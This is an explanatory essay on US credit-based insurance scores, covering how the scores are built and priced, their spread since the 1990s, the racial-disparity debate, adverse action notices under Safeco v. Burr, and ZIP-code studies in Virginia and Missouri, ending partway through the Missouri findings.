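# What the Credit-Based Insurance Score Controversy Shows About Detecting Harm from Opaque Models

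## How a credit-based insurance score is built and used

A credit-based insurance score is a number that predicts how much a customer will cost an insurer in claims. The insurer, or a company that sells scores to insurers, computes it from the customer's credit record. An ordinary credit score uses the same record to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Most US car and home insurers now base their prices partly on insurance scores, a practice that dates from the 1990s.

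Insurers defend the scores as a way to match prices to risk. Consumer and civil rights groups object that nobody has established why a credit record should predict a car accident, and that Black and Hispanic customers, whose scores are much lower on average, end up paying more. Companies keep most of the models secret, and much of what the public knows about the method comes from *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study of car insurance that Congress ordered from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. FTC staff met with insurers and score developers and then built their own score.

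### Pooling, underwriting and rating

Insurance works because the total losses of a large group are far easier to predict than the losses of one person. In the FTC's example, a driver has a 1 percent risk of an accident costing $10,000. The expected loss is $100, and a driver who dislikes uncertainty will pay $100 or somewhat more to remove that risk. An insurer with 100,000 customers cannot tell which of them will crash, but it may be able to forecast the number of crashes with a small margin of error, so it takes on much less uncertainty than its customers get rid of. This only works if the losses are mostly independent. Selling flood cover to everyone on a single flood plain reduces risk much less, since the same flood hits them all.

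If an insurer charged every customer the same price, careful drivers would subsidize risky ones. A rival that could tell them apart could then win over the careful drivers by charging slightly less, leaving the first insurer with the customers who cost more than they pay. Insurers therefore compete on how well they predict risk, which is also the reason they give for keeping their models secret. For decades they have grouped drivers by age, gender, marital status, place of residence and driving history, among other things, and used each group's average losses to help set its price.

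Pricing usually takes two steps. In underwriting, the insurer either turns the applicant away or places them in a risk pool, which determines the base premium. In rating, it adjusts the base premium up or down for further characteristics. Rating is mostly multiplication, as the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA explains in its study of Illinois price filings, *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026). The insurer takes a base rate for one type of coverage on one vehicle, multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic it considers, and then adds up the results for all coverages and vehicles. In ORCAA's illustration, the factor is 1.0 for a driver with one past accident, 1.3 for a driver with two, and 1.8 for a driver with three or more.

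Some insurers told the FTC that they used the score in underwriting, where a company might combine it with an applicant's recent claims to choose the pool. Others used it in rating, either as a separate discount or mark-up at the end or as part of the whole scheme, so that its effect depended on other factors. In the second case, a good score might earn a young single man a larger or smaller discount than it earns a middle-aged married one. The FTC knew of no company that used the score at both steps, though a company could. The choice of step matters to anyone trying to measure the effect from outside, because a score used in underwriting may appear only as a different base premium and never as a charge for credit.

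Every insurer that used scores applied them to new customers, but practice at renewal varied. Some states limited the use of scores at renewal, others required insurers to update them, and some companies left existing customers alone to avoid damaging the relationship.

### From credit record to prediction

To build a score, a developer starts with a sample of past policies and their known losses over a set period, called the exposure period. The developer takes each customer's credit information from the start of that period, fits a statistical model that predicts the losses from it, and then applies the model to other people. The FTC's data followed this pattern, with policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 and credit records from a June 2000 archive. Later credit records would be unsuitable because an accident can itself lead to unpaid bills, so the model would partly be predicting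 losses from their own effects. The method also assumes that the relationship between credit information and claims is the same in the sample years as in the years when the insurer uses the score.

Developers differ over what the model should predict. The simplest target is claim frequency, which is either the likelihood that a customer files a claim or the expected number of claims in a given period. It suits cases where credit records help to predict how often people claim but not how much each claim costs. The FTC found roughly this pattern in car insurance. After adjusting for other risk factors, it found that the tenth of customers with the lowest scores filed property damage claims about 1.7 times as often as the tenth with the highest scores, while the average size of a claim hardly varied with score. The exception was comprehensive coverage, which pays for losses such as theft, fire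 and hail.

Credit-based insurance scores were most often built to predict the loss ratio, at least when the FTC was writing. The loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums received. It is usually either zero or above one for a single customer, but for a group it normally falls between zero and one, since otherwise the insurer would struggle to make money. The loss ratio is useful because premiums already reflect factors such as age and driving record. If customers with many late payments have a higher loss ratio than everyone else, their credit records contain information that the existing prices missed. But if an insurer already charges low scorers more, their loss ratio is lower as a result, and a new model built on that insurer's data will tend to understate how much information credit adds.

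The third target is total claims cost, which actuaries call the pure premium. For this target, the developer has to account for the non-credit factors explicitly. The developer can scale each customer's losses by an index of the customer's risk based on those factors, or put the credit variables into the same model as everything else. The combined model can, for example, give the age of a person's oldest account less weight among young drivers, but it may not produce a separate score. MetLife didn't use a score either. It sorted applicants into risk categories using rules about combinations of items in their credit reports.

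Whatever the target, developers draw on five kinds of credit information. The FTC gave these as typical:

| Kind of information | Typical items | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Late payments, debts in collection, bankruptcies, court judgments | Lowers it |
| Search for new credit | Inquiries, newly opened accounts | Lowers it |
| Use of available credit | Balances as a share of credit limits | A high share lowers it |
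| Length of history | Age of the oldest account, average age of all accounts | Greater age raises it |
| Types of credit | Store, oil company and travel cards; share of accounts that are major bank cards or mortgages | Store, oil company and travel cards lower it; a high share of bank cards or mortgages raises it |

Ordinary FICO credit scores use much the same data as insurance scores but weight it differently. Payment history counts for 35 percent of a FICO score, the amount of credit in use for 30, length of history for 15, and recent applications and the mix of accounts for 10 each, according to *Credit Scoring and Insurance* (Wu and Birnbaum, 2007). The report was written for two advocacy groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Center for Economic Justice, and calls for a ban on insurance scoring, but its list of actual scoring rules is useful regardless of one's view of the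 ban. The list comes from the consumer group Texas Watch, which examined some of the models that insurers used in Texas. Customers could lose points for having fewer than two credit cards, a car loan, or even one store card, or for not using any account in the past month. Somebody who paid off a thirty-year mortgage risked losing the oldest account on file.

The same factor can raise a score in one model and lower it in another. The FTC listed oil company cards among the factors that typically make a customer look riskier, but Texas Watch found that customers gained points for having one. In the FTC's own model, an oil company card also went with a better score.

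### The statistics behind the score

Most insurers now price with generalized linear models, a technique that reached the industry in the 1990s, according to the R Street Institute's *Determining Auto and Homeowner Insurance Prices*. Ordinary linear regression fits insurance claims poorly because most policies have no claim in a given year, and most claims are for hundreds or low thousands of dollars, while a few run to tens or hundreds of thousands. A generalized linear model lets the analyst choose a probability distribution with that shape. The usual choices are the Poisson for the number of claims, the gamma for the size of a claim, and the Tweedie, which compounds the two, for total cost.

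The analyst also typically models the logarithm of the expected cost as a sum of effects:

log(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x describes the customer (for example, 1 if the driver had an accident last year and 0 if not), and each b is a number the computer estimates from the data. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so every characteristic contributes a multiplier. A multiplier of 2 doubles predicted claims. Models of this form naturally lead to price filings full of multiplicative factors. Because the model estimates all the multipliers at once, it can separate the effect of a short credit history from the effect of being young, provided age is in the model. If the analyst leaves a trait out, the variables correlated with it pick up part of its effect.

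The FTC documented each step in building its own score. The staff started with 180 variables summarizing each person's credit report. ChoicePoint, a data company that sells insurance scores, used the same variables to build its own models, according to the FTC economist Leary in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*. The staff first predicted each customer's claims from non-credit factors, then divided actual claims by the prediction to measure how much better or worse the customer had turned out than expected. They cut each credit variable into bands, splitting it wherever the split made the biggest difference to that ratio. They then used forward selection to choose among the variables, picking the most predictive one, then the one that added most to the first, and so on. Finally, they ran a generalized linear model of actual claims on all the ordinary risk factors and the selected credit variables,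 and the multipliers on the credit variables became the scorecard.

The FTC stopped at fifteen variables, a number it called arbitrary. A stopping rule based on statistical significance tended to select fewer than ten. The first five variables added came one from each of the five kinds of credit information, and six of the fifteen concerned delinquency.

Reading a scorecard one line at a time can mislead. In the FTC's scorecard, one line improves the score for a delinquency on a particular type of account. Another variable already lowers the score heavily for delinquencies in general, and this line adjusts for the fact that, in these data, being late on that type of account was a weaker sign of risk than being late on others.

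### An invented example

Ana and Ben are imaginary drivers who differ only in their credit. They live on the same street, are the same age, drive the same model of car, have equally clean driving records and buy the same coverage. The factors below are real ones from the FTC's scorecard, and for simplicity the two drivers match on the other ten variables.

| Credit variable | Ana | Factor | Ben | Factor |
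|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain delinquencies or adverse public records | None | 1.14 | One | 1.00 |
| Accounts with a balance above 75% of the limit | 0 | 1.25 | 4 | 1.04 |
| Average age of bank card accounts | 120 months | 0.87 | 36 months | 0.80 |
| Inquiry measure | 0 | 1.31 | 5 | 1.13 |
| Accounts 30 or more days late in the past year | 0 | 1.36 | 2 | 1.13 |
| Product | | 2.21 | | 1.06 |

The FTC set up its score so that a higher number means lower predicted risk. Dividing 2.21 by 1.06 gives about 2.1, so the model predicts that Ben's claims will cost roughly twice as much as Ana's.

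The insurer then turns the scores into prices. Suppose it groups scores into bands, with a price factor of 0.80 for Ana's band and 1.50 for Ben's. Suppose also that the base premium is $600 a year and that both drivers have factors of 0.90 for a clean record, 1.10 for the car and 1.20 for the neighborhood. Before the credit factor, each driver's premium is $600 × 0.90 × 1.10 × 1.20 = $712.80. Ana pays $712.80 × 0.80 = $570.24, and Ben pays $712.80 × 1.50 = $1,069.20, about $499 more.

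Ben's factor is 1.875 times Ana's, and a gap of this size is realistic. ORCAA compared the lowest and highest credit factors that six Illinois insurers filed in 2025. The highest factor was 1.37 to 2.77 times the lowest for bodily injury coverage, depending on the company, and 1.31 to 2.04 times for property damage. Most customers fall between these extremes. The office of the Illinois secretary of state commissioned the study, according to the public radio station WGLT (2026). The secretary wants credit banned as a pricing factor and his office supplied the tables, so the six companies may not be typical, though the factors come from the insurers' filings. NerdWallet's *What to Know About a Credit-Based Insurance Score* cites the site's August 2026 analysis, which put average car insurance rates for drivers with poor credit 67 percent above those for drivers with good credit.

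Ben's price reflects the average record of people with scores like his, and he may well never have an accident. In the FTC's data, the lowest-scoring tenth of customers filed about 12 collision claims a year for every hundred cars, and the highest-scoring tenth filed about 5. Even in the lowest-scoring tenth, the great majority of customers filed none.

### How the scores spread

Insurers considered applicants' credit long before credit scores existed, and some would not write a homeowners policy for an applicant with a recent bankruptcy. In the early 1980s insurers and others began to examine whether more of the credit record might be useful, and by the early 1990s some were using it formally, though in fairly simple ways. In 1993 Fair Isaac (now FICO), which already made credit scores for lenders, released the first modern insurance score, which predicted the likelihood of claims on homeowners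 policies. Fair Isaac released a car insurance score in 1995, and ChoicePoint released a competing one at about the same time. Both car scores predicted loss ratios. The FTC's staff got these dates in e-mails from employees of the two companies.

The scores then became easier to adopt because actuaries were learning to use generalized linear models and insurers were merging scattered records into single databases, which gave researchers the loss data they needed. Some companies started to develop their own scores. Competition was much of the motive. In the early 1990s the insurer Progressive, which had developed sophisticated risk prediction in its other lines of business, moved into the lower-risk part of the car insurance market. It looked for drivers whom other companies were overcharging relative to their risk and offered them the same coverage for less. Many established insurers responded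 by developing and using credit scores. The FTC, which relied on a Harvard Business School case study for this account, thought they would have had reason to do so anyway, but that Progressive probably led them to do so sooner.

Insurers seem to have adopted credit scoring fastest around the turn of the century. Insurance Journal (2001) reported a study by the research firm Conning, which found that over half of the insurers using credit data had begun within the previous three years. Wu and Birnbaum cite a Conning survey, covered by *Business Week* in January 2002, in which 92 percent of car insurers used credit scores. By the time of the FTC's report, all fifteen of the largest car insurers, which together held 72 percent of the market in 2005, used them.

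Industry participants estimated that, by market share, about half of the insurers using scores had their own model and half bought scores from outside vendors. Among the buyers, about two-thirds used ChoicePoint's score and one-third used Fair Isaac's. Developing a score takes a lot of loss data and money, and a Fair Isaac speaker in 2006 counted only six companies with their own model. Those six must have been very large to make up about half the market.

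FICO's latest estimate is that about 95 percent of car insurers and 85 percent of home insurers use the scores in states that allow it. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2026) repeats the estimate; it is published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate. FICO sells the scores and benefits if they look standard, but its estimate roughly fits the earlier evidence. A few states, including California and Hawaii, keep credit out of car insurance prices.

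### Disparity, discrimination and proxies

People who argue about the scores often use "discrimination" to mean different things. Chibanda (2022), in *Defining Discrimination in Insurance*, collected the competing definitions for the Casualty Actuarial Society and declined to choose among them. The definitions below are the ones that matter for credit scores.

A *disparity* is a difference in average scores or prices between groups, whatever its cause. Chibanda gives an example from the American Academy of Actuaries. If a minority group is younger than the general population, and young drivers pay more, the group will pay more on average even if no insurer considers race.

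In insurance law, *unfair discrimination* means charging different prices to people with the same expected losses, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. Under this standard, an insurer may charge Ben more than Ana if people with credit records like his cost more to insure.

*Disparate impact* is a legal theory under which a neutral rule can be unlawful, even if nobody intended harm, because it burdens a protected class (a group defined by a trait, such as race, on which the law forbids discrimination) without sufficient justification. Much depends on whether the rule has a necessary relationship to a legitimate interest. Even specialists can get this step backwards. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Errata for "Defining Discrimination in Insurance"* (2022) corrected a flowchart in Chibanda's paper that had swapped "yes" and "no" there. According to minutes from the National Council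 of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers (NCOIL, 2021), a committee chair maintained that disparate impact had, as a general matter, always been legal in insurance.

A *proxy effect* is the part of a variable's predictive power that comes from its correlation with an omitted trait such as race. If one racial group had both lower scores and higher average claims for reasons unrelated to credit, a model without race would attribute some of those extra claims to the score. An analyst can measure the effect by adding race to the model and seeing how much the score's influence shrinks. When the FTC did this in 2007, the score's influence shrank only slightly.

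## What outsiders could see, and who complained first

Measuring a proxy effect requires data linking each customer's score, claims and race. For about the first ten years of insurance scoring, nobody seems to have had such data. Insurers had the scores and claims, policyholders had their bills, and agents and consumer groups had whatever they could piece together from clients and a few state filings.

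### What outsiders could not test

Insurers kept their scoring models and most of their own research on credit and claims private as trade secrets, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Without the model, an outsider cannot run many people's credit records through it, compare different groups' scores, or take out one variable at a time to see which ones widen the gap between groups.

Even the FTC's report doesn't fully describe the variables in its scorecard. FTC staff used ChoicePoint's variables, and ChoicePoint considered the descriptions of some of them proprietary, so six of the fifteen variables in the published scorecard have labels such as "Variable B" and a vague description. Two of the five credit lines in the example of Ana and Ben are vague for this reason. Some insurers couldn't have run the test either. The car insurer GEICO received each applicant's score and the facts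 that had most influenced it, but its contract gave it no access to the credit reports, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007).

Some states required insurers to publish their models. Companies told the FTC that most insurers responded by writing separate models for those states, to limit the effect of publication on their business elsewhere. ChoicePoint was an important exception, since it made its Attract car insurance score and some other models public. Where insurers did use separate models, a consumer group that found a penalty for store cards in a published model could not assume that the same company's customers in other states lost points for them. Nor could it assume much about other companies. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* examined models in Georgia in 2006 and found, as Wu and Birnbaum recount, that different insurers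 could score the same person completely differently.

Outsiders could not have compared racial groups even with a full set of models and scores, because insurers did not record race. An insurers' association said so when Texas released its study of credit scoring at the end of 2004, according to Claims Journal, and added that insurers did not collect income either. The missing data blocked the simplest test, which is to compare the average scores of Black, Hispanic and white customers. Insurers offered the lack of data as a defense, and another trade group called the scores "colorblind." That is a fair answer to the charge that companies set prices by race on purpose, but it does not show whether average scores differ by race, which a company with no record of race could not have determined for its own customers.

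Analysts therefore had to get data on race from another source. The FTC used Social Security Administration records, but it needed a Social Security number or date of birth from the credit report to match them to customers, so the analysis excluded most customers without a usable credit report. For income, the FTC had only the median for each customer's neighborhood.

A customer saw only a price. To find out how the score had affected it, the customer would have needed a second quote from the same company, based on the same details except for credit. Few people had any reason to ask for one. In 2005, when the scores had been on sale for more than a decade, the Government Accountability Office published a telephone survey of 1,578 consumers. Wu and Birnbaum cite its finding that 36 percent knew credit history could affect their insurance, 42 percent believed it could not, and the rest did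 not know.

Applicants to GEICO, for example, could see little of how the company decided what to charge them. They called one toll-free number, and an agent for four GEICO companies placed them in one of the four, partly on the basis of credit. Two of the companies sold "preferred" policies at low rates, and the other two charged more. The full *Safeco* opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, notes that nothing in the record suggested that GEICO told applicants about this structure. Applicants placed in a more expensive company may not have known that a cheaper one existed.

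The last gap was data on people who applied but did not become customers. The FTC's car insurance data covered only policies in force at five companies, so it left out anyone those companies had refused or who had gone elsewhere after a high quote. Without records of these applicants, nobody could test whether scores made insurance harder to get, or harder for minority applicants in particular. The Hartford and MetLife told the FTC that scores had allowed them to insure higher-risk people they would previously have turned away, but the FTC obtained no data to check this claim either.

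The FTC looked for indirect signs of harm in the state-run programs that sell car insurance to drivers whom no private company will take. The share of cars in these programs fell in the late 1990s and leveled off after 2000, and the pattern was nearly the same in states that allowed credit scoring and states that did not. This is some evidence that scores did not push large numbers of drivers out of the private market. But drivers whom one company refused and another accepted at a higher price would not appear in these figures.

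The Center for Economic Justice (2008), a nonprofit that represents low-income and minority consumers, raised the problem when the FTC was planning its later study of home insurance. This time the FTC intended to use a Section 6(b) order, which compels companies to hand over information. The center called application data essential and predicted that insurers would say they did not keep it. In that case, the center wanted state regulators, who clearly had the authority, to make insurers start collecting it.

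### Adverse action notices and *Safeco v. Burr*

Customers had one legal way to learn that credit had affected their price. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company that takes an "adverse action" against a customer based on a credit report must notify the customer. For an insurer, an adverse action means refusing or canceling a policy, increasing a charge, or making the terms worse. As the Supreme Court summarized the requirement, the company must point out the adverse action, explain how to reach the agency that supplied the report, and tell the customer they can get a free copy and dispute its accuracy.

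Congress designed the notice to help people correct their records, and it is much less useful for anything else. The Court's list does not include the price the customer would have paid with different credit. A customer who got a notice might discover somebody else's unpaid loan on file, but would not learn how often other people, of any race, got one.

For years insurers also disagreed about which customers should get a notice that credit had affected their price. Some sent nothing to new customers, reasoning that a first price cannot be an "increase," according to the law firm Simpson Thacher. Others sent a notice only if the applicant would have done better with a "neutral" score, one calculated without credit history. In March 2000 an FTC staff member wrote to an insurance company's lawyer that applicants were due a notice if a more favorable report would have brought a lower price, but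 the letter was informal and did not bind the agency. Most of the growth in credit scoring happened while the rule was unsettled, and many new customers probably never learned that their credit had mattered.

Two lawsuits brought the question to the Supreme Court. Ajene Edo applied to GEICO, which offered him a standard policy at rates above its best. GEICO had once notified everyone who did not get a preferred policy, but it had since switched to the neutral-score test. Edo would have received the same offer with a neutral score, so GEICO sent him no notice. Safeco offered Charles Burr and Shannon Massey rates above its best and sent no notice, because it believed the law did not cover first-time applicants. All three sued, hoping to represent other customers. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court sided with them and held that an insurer must send a notice whenever better credit would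 have meant a lower price.

The Supreme Court reversed both decisions on June 4, 2007. It agreed with the customers that a first price can count as an increase, so insurers can owe notices to new applicants. But it held that an insurer owes one only if the credit report made the price higher than it would have been if the company had ignored credit, regardless of what someone with perfect credit would pay. GEICO therefore owed Edo no notice. The customers also had to show that a violation was knowing or reckless. Safeco had misread the law, but its reading was reasonable enough that the company had not acted recklessly.

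Whether a driver gets a notice depends on which credit factor the insurer treats as neutral. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben would each pay $712.80 before the credit factor. If the neutral factor is 1.00, Ben, with a factor of 1.50, gets a notice. A third driver with a factor of 0.95 pays $677.16, about $107 more than Ana, and does not. If the neutral factor is 1.20, a driver with a factor of 1.15 pays about $249 more than Ana and gets no notice.

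The Court accepted that under its rule some people would not get a notice that might have led them to an error in their file, but it thought the alternative was worse. Only a minority of customers get the best rates, so under the Ninth Circuit's rule nearly everyone would receive a notice, and the notices would "go the way of junk mail." Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, agreed with the outcome but not with this reasoning. Federal law lets each company choose its own neutral score, and he expected many of those scores to be low because the typical applicant without a credit record is not a good credit risk. He thought "many (if not most)" consumers could end up never learning that their credit was costing them money. The Court had little evidence either way, and said it did not know how often people with errors in their files would go without a notice.

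For renewals, the Court instead used the customer's previous price as the baseline. An existing customer whose price goes up because of credit is owed a notice even if the new price is still below the neutral one. Existing customers were therefore better able than new ones to find out about the scores, and they appear often among the early complaints.

### Agents, policyholders and regulators

The first arguments were among regulators in the 1990s and mostly concerned credit reports rather than scores. In 1997 the NAIC, the state regulators' association, adopted a white paper on credit and underwriting that weighed the arguments and made general recommendations but did not propose a ban. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Look To Demystify Credit Scoring* (2001) attributed the dispute's return to changes in practice. Scores had largely replaced credit reports, and credit now often played a prominent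 part in rating as well as in underwriting, which had been the NAIC's focus.

Insurance agents complained because they had to explain the results to their clients. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that W. Cloyce Anders, president-elect of the Independent Insurance Agents of America, testified to a meeting of state legislators in March 2002. He said that exemplary clients were unexpectedly losing their policies or facing steep increases, and that people with little or no credit history were struggling to find affordable coverage. He relied on the experience of his members, who dealt with many customers and could tell when a price didn't fit a driving record. He didn't ask for a law, but hoped other companies would copy Progressive, which told customers about its use of credit and did not refuse or cancel policies because of it.

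Wes Bissett, who handled state government affairs for the same association, said in PropertyCasualty360's *Credit Scoring Education Efforts Pay Off* (2003) that agents understood that scores correlated strongly with claims but were frustrated by how some companies used the scores. Neither account mentions race. Agents noticed individual customers whose prices seemed wrong, and a modest difference between group averages would not stand out in that way.

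Policyholders could see their bills and sometimes got an explanation. Wu and Birnbaum collected seven cases from newspapers and court files, and the table includes five of them.

| Customer | Change in price | What was on the credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Jose DeHoyos, Texas | Up 25 percent after 26 years with Allstate | Two late payments totaling $131 |
| Kathryn Perry | Car insurance from $435 a year to an offer of $6,000 | Six months of late bills after her daughter died |
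| James White | Home insurance up 60 percent | About two dozen inquiries, over half of them unsolicited |
| Pat and Clyde Henry, Ohio | Home insurance from $286 to $596 a year | No mortgage or cards, and so no score |
| Donald Tonack, Oregon | Car insurance up 11 percent after 17 years with the company | No credit card |

Wu and Birnbaum wanted a ban and no doubt chose striking cases, so the table doesn't show how often such cases occurred. It is more useful for showing who complained. All seven customers already had a policy and could compare the new price with the old one. New customers, to whom insurers applied the scores most consistently, could not make this comparison, so they had the least reason to complain.

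State regulators had the legal power to get better evidence, but for some time they could not agree on whether to use it. In early 2002 an NAIC working group heard from Washington, Connecticut, Oregon, Florida and Maryland about what those states were doing, and planned to finish its work by September. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Session Hits Credit Scoring* (2002) described some of the regulators as skeptical of the timetable. The group was leaning toward a new actuarial study of whether credit history was connected with claims. Several members considered inadequate the two earlier studies, one by the consulting firm Tillinghast in 1997 and one by Virginia's insurance bureau in 1999, in part because they covered underwriting and not rating, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Face Uphill Credit Score Battle* (2002).

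Better evidence on prediction soon arrived, mostly from the industry, and the FTC later reviewed it. In a 2000 study by James Monaghan, an actuary at MetLife, customers with the worst values on items such as late payments often had loss ratios about 50 percent higher than those with the best values for car insurance, and over 90 percent higher for home insurance. In 2003 EPIC Actuaries, a firm hired by insurance trade associations, found a strong relationship between scores and claims across several companies. Researchers at the University of Texas reached a similar result that March with data from five Texas insurers. Wu and Birnbaum objected that nobody had released the data behind the industry studies, so independent analysts could not check them. That was a reasonable complaint, though the FTC later found the same relationship in its own analysis. As the FTC describes them, the three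 studies tested whether scores predicted losses, and none measured how scores differed by race.

The regulators did not fill that gap together. *A Credit Scoring Debate At NAIC* (Ha, 2003) reported that a consumer advocate accused them of failing to act on a practice that could be unfair to poor and minority applicants. In September 2003, PropertyCasualty360's *Credit-Score Provider* (2003) reported that the NAIC had decided to leave studies of disparate impact to individual states. Jeffery Skelton of ChoicePoint welcomed the decision and told a meeting of insurers that marketplace evidence showed no disparate impact on minorities. It is hard to see what evidence he could have had, since insurers did not record race. After nearly two years, the working group settled for a list of best practices, such as not basing a decision on credit alone. Insurers called even this "backdoor" regulation,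 according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Panel OKs Credit Score Best Practices* (2004).

### Birny Birnbaum's case

The most persistent critic was Birny Birnbaum, director of the Center for Economic Justice and co-author of the 2007 report with Wu. *Addressing Systemic Racism in Insurance* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes him as an economist and former insurance regulator. In *Insurers’ Use of Consumer Credit Information for Underwriting and Rating Personal Lines* (Birnbaum, 2002), he told a meeting of actuaries that credit scoring was inherently unfair and broke their profession's own principles for sorting customers by risk.

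In March 2003 he wrote a report on minority and low-income customers for Ohio's civil rights commission. A trade group representing 715 insurers replied that scores "cannot be used as a proxy to determine a person's ethnicity or income," according to Insurance Journal's *NAII* (2003). This was literally correct. In the FTC's later data, non-Hispanic whites were a majority even of the lowest-scoring tenth of customers, so a low score alone is weak evidence of an individual's race. But the complaint was about differences in average scores, which can still be wide between groups.

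Birnbaum's evidence on race was indirect. His center posted scoring models from Texas on its website, and he argued that the variables in them had more to do with a person's economic position than with paying bills on time. The models showed how a racial gap could arise, because wealth and access to credit differ by race, but a list of variables wasn't enough to calculate its size. After the Texas study he went further and said that race or income was the best predictor of a person's score. Later measurements supported him on the lower average scores of Black and Hispanic customers, but the FTC found a much weaker relationship between income and scores, though it had only neighborhood income figures.

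He also used insurers' financial results. In the 2007 report he calculated that the loss ratio for car liability insurance fell from 72.7 percent in 2001 to 57.9 percent in 2006, and that insurers overcharged customers by about $67 billion between 2003 and 2006. He also pointed to a 2005 talk to investors in which Allstate's chief executive described moving from 7 basic price levels to 384 potential ones and said this kind of pricing had raised the industry's profits. The figures cast doubt on the industry's claim that scoring merely moved premiums from some customers to others. But loss ratios can fall for many reasons, and he wrote only that scoring "may" have contributed. National totals also could not show which customers had paid too much.

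### Texas and Congress order studies

By the time the NAIC left the question to the states, Texas had taken it up. Senate Bill 14, passed in 2003, ordered the Texas Department of Insurance to study the use of credit information and report back. (The FTC's report dates the order to 2004, the year of the department's first results.) In a Scripps Howard poll in the spring of 2003, which Wu and Birnbaum cite, 68 percent of Texans who responded favored banning the use of credit history in insurance.

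The 2003 legislation also required the state's insurance commissioner to set "the allowable differences in rates" that insurers could charge solely because of credit scores. When the study came out, Birnbaum complained that the commissioner had still not done so, according to Claims Journal. For the study, the department obtained policy data from six large insurers, matched customers to race records held by another state agency, and found lower average scores among Black and Hispanic customers.

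Congress acted on December 4, 2003, when the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, or FACT Act, became law. Section 215 of the act ordered the FTC and the Federal Reserve Board to study both ordinary credit scores and insurance scores. The FTC reprinted the full text, in which Congress asked for four things:

- the effects of the scores on the "availability and affordability of financial products and services," including home and car insurance;
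- the statistical relationship between scores and actual losses, with "a multivariate analysis that controls for prohibited factors," meaning traits such as race on which lenders may not discriminate, and for other known risk factors;
- the effects on different groups, defined by traits such as place of residence, income, race, religion, age, sex and marital status, and whether insurers and lenders could get "comparable results through the use of factors with less negative impact";
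- how widely businesses used the scores, and which factors the scores took into account or left out.

These questions go well beyond what the agents and policyholders had raised. The second request led to the test for a proxy effect. The last part of the third led to the search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. Because insurers did not record race, Congress asked for the group comparisons "to the extent information is currently available or is available through proxies."

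The FTC's study was due on December 4, 2005, two years after the law's enactment. Congress also required the agency to consult regulators, civil rights organizations and consumer groups about its methods. The FTC asked for comments on the study's design in June 2004 and for data and studies in February 2005, and received nearly 200 comments. It published its report on car insurance in July 2007, about nineteen months late, and planned a separate one on home insurance.

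Section 215 did not specify where the insurance data should come from. The FTC could have compelled companies to supply it, but for the car study it relied on data provided by five insurers, which had 27 percent of the market in 2000. They had already given the same data to EPIC Actuaries for the industry's own study. The Center for Economic Justice later dismissed it as "simply data insurers choose to provide." The FTC did much more than repeat the industry's work, adding race, further credit variables and an independent record of claims from other sources, but the companies had decided which policies it could start from.

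## Comparing scores across ZIP codes in Virginia and Missouri

Four years before Congress ordered its study, Virginia's insurance regulator looked for a link between scores and race without knowing any customer's race. The method starts with the average score in each ZIP code (a US postal area), which an insurer or score vendor can calculate using customers' addresses. An analyst combines these averages with census data on the racial makeup and income of each area, then fits a regression line to estimate how much the average score changes as the minority share of the population rises.

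Because insurers did not record race, comparing average scores across ZIP codes was the first test for racial disparity that regulators could run on a whole state. It also required insurers to disclose little, since a ZIP code average reveals no individual's record and very little about the scoring model.

In 1998 the insurer Progressive told the NAIC that average scores were about the same in densely and thinly populated areas. The National Association of Independent Insurers (NAII) repeated this to Alaska's legislature in 2003 as evidence against the charge of discrimination. But density is a poor stand-in for race, since a dense neighborhood can be mostly white or mostly Black.

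### Virginia's unpublished analysis

Agents had complained to Virginia's Bureau of Insurance that credit scoring was a form of redlining, which means refusing or overcharging customers because of their neighborhood. To check, the bureau obtained data from a major scoring company, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *The Use by Insurers of an Insured's or Applicant's Credit Information* (2016). The regulator compared the data, apparently average scores by ZIP code from the credit bureau TransUnion, with 1989 census figures on household income and racial mix.

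In its December 1999 report, the bureau wrote that nothing in the analysis led it to conclude that "income or race alone is a reliable predictor of credit scores." It therefore concluded that scoring was an ineffective tool for redlining. It did not publish the averages or the results of the comparison. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Use of Credit History for Personal Lines of Insurance* (2002), a review for the NAIC, does not comment directly on the conclusion because the bureau left out all the supporting data.

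NAII, an insurance industry trade group, told Alaska legislators that Virginia's bureau "could find no support for charges of unfair discrimination." That claim goes well beyond the bureau's sentence, which is only about whether race reliably predicts scores.

Alaska's regulator compared areas in 2003 and cautiously suggested that customers in richer, mostly white ZIP codes might be less affected by the use of credit. Progressive objected that the regulator had no credit data and had instead measured who got "preferred" policies. Fewer customers in the poorer areas with larger minority populations got preferred policies, whether or not the insurer used credit. The objection is fair, and a regulator needs actual scores to answer it.

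### Missouri's figures

Missouri obtained scores by ZIP code, and Kabler (2004), a research supervisor at the state's insurance department, reported the results for the department in *Insurance-Based Credit Scores*. He thought that earlier studies had left open whether scores were related to income or race. An insurers' association had found no correlation between income and scores in 1998, but its marketing sample left out poorer people, renters and people who had recently moved. A 2003 survey for Washington State matched telephone interviews to scores but reached too few minority customers to draw conclusions about race.

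Kabler asked Missouri's 20 largest car and home insurers for data from 1999 to 2001, and 12 had used one scoring product for long enough to be useful. (These are not exactly 12 firms, because he sometimes combined sister companies or counted one insurer's car and home business separately.) For each ZIP code, the 12 insurers supplied the average score and the share of insured cars or homes in each of five score bands of equal width. Kabler joined these data to the 2000 census and counted African American and Hispanic residents as minority. He gave more weight to ZIP codes with more policies.

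Averaged over the 12 analyses, the fitted line is:

average score = 0.18 − 0.012 × (percent minority)

A ZIP code with no minority residents is 0.18 standard deviations above the company's mean score, and an all-minority one would be about 1 standard deviation below it. No ZIP code was entirely minority, though several were more than 95 percent.

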